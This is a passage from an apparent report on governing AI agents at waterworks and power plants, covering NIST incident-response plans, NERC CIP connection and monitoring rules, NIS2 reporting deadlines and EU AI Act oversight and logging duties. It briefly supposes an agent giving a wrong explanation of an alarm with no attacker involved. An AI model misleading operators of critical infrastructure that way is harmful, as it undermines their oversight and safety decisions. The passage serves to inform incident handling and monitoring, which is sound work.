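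TechRadar also objects that the document is written for the developers, although about half of the incidents that leading AI companies disclosed between July and October 2026 reached an outside party. It adds that the monitoring advice covers the model, the surrounding software, the host and the network, but omits the accounts and tokens that a deployed agent acts through. A plant that follows the practices should therefore add the identity records described above.

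NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on 2 November about a May workshop with more than 400 participants. It lists an update of NIST's incident-response guidelines among the next steps. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering guidance with one part on attacks against AI systems and possibly another on misuse and malfunction. The second part would cover an agent that gives a wrong explanation with no attacker involved.

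### Binding rules

Electricity companies in North America have to follow NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection standards, which cover the systems that matter most to the grid. Two of these standards, CIP-005-7 and CIP-010-4, took effect in October 2022. CIP-005-7 requires companies to state a reason for each inbound or outbound connection they permit at the electronic perimeter of those systems, and to deny all others by default. CIP-010-4 requires them to record a baseline and authorise changes to it. If an agent inside the perimeter called an outside model, the company would need a documented reason for that connection.

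A newer standard, CIP-015-1, requires monitoring inside the perimeter. The US energy regulator approved it in June 2025. Control centres have until October 2028 to comply, and the other sites it covers have until October 2030. None of these standards applies to waterworks.

In the EU, the NIS2 Directive generally applies to drinking-water suppliers of medium size and above. Member states had until 17 October 2024 to write it into national law, though many were late. The directive requires risk management that includes incident handling, business continuity and supply-chain security, so it covers both the isolation plan and the model provider's contract. After a significant incident, a supplier has to send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. A supplier that had to ask its model provider for the logs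 might miss the first two deadlines.

The EU's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they are intended as safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for these systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties include human oversight and, for the organisation using the system, keeping its automatic logs for at least six months. It is unclear whether an agent that only explains chlorine alarms is a safety component, so the works should get a legal opinion before the duties take effect. An agent that set the chlorine dose would be much more likely to count as one.
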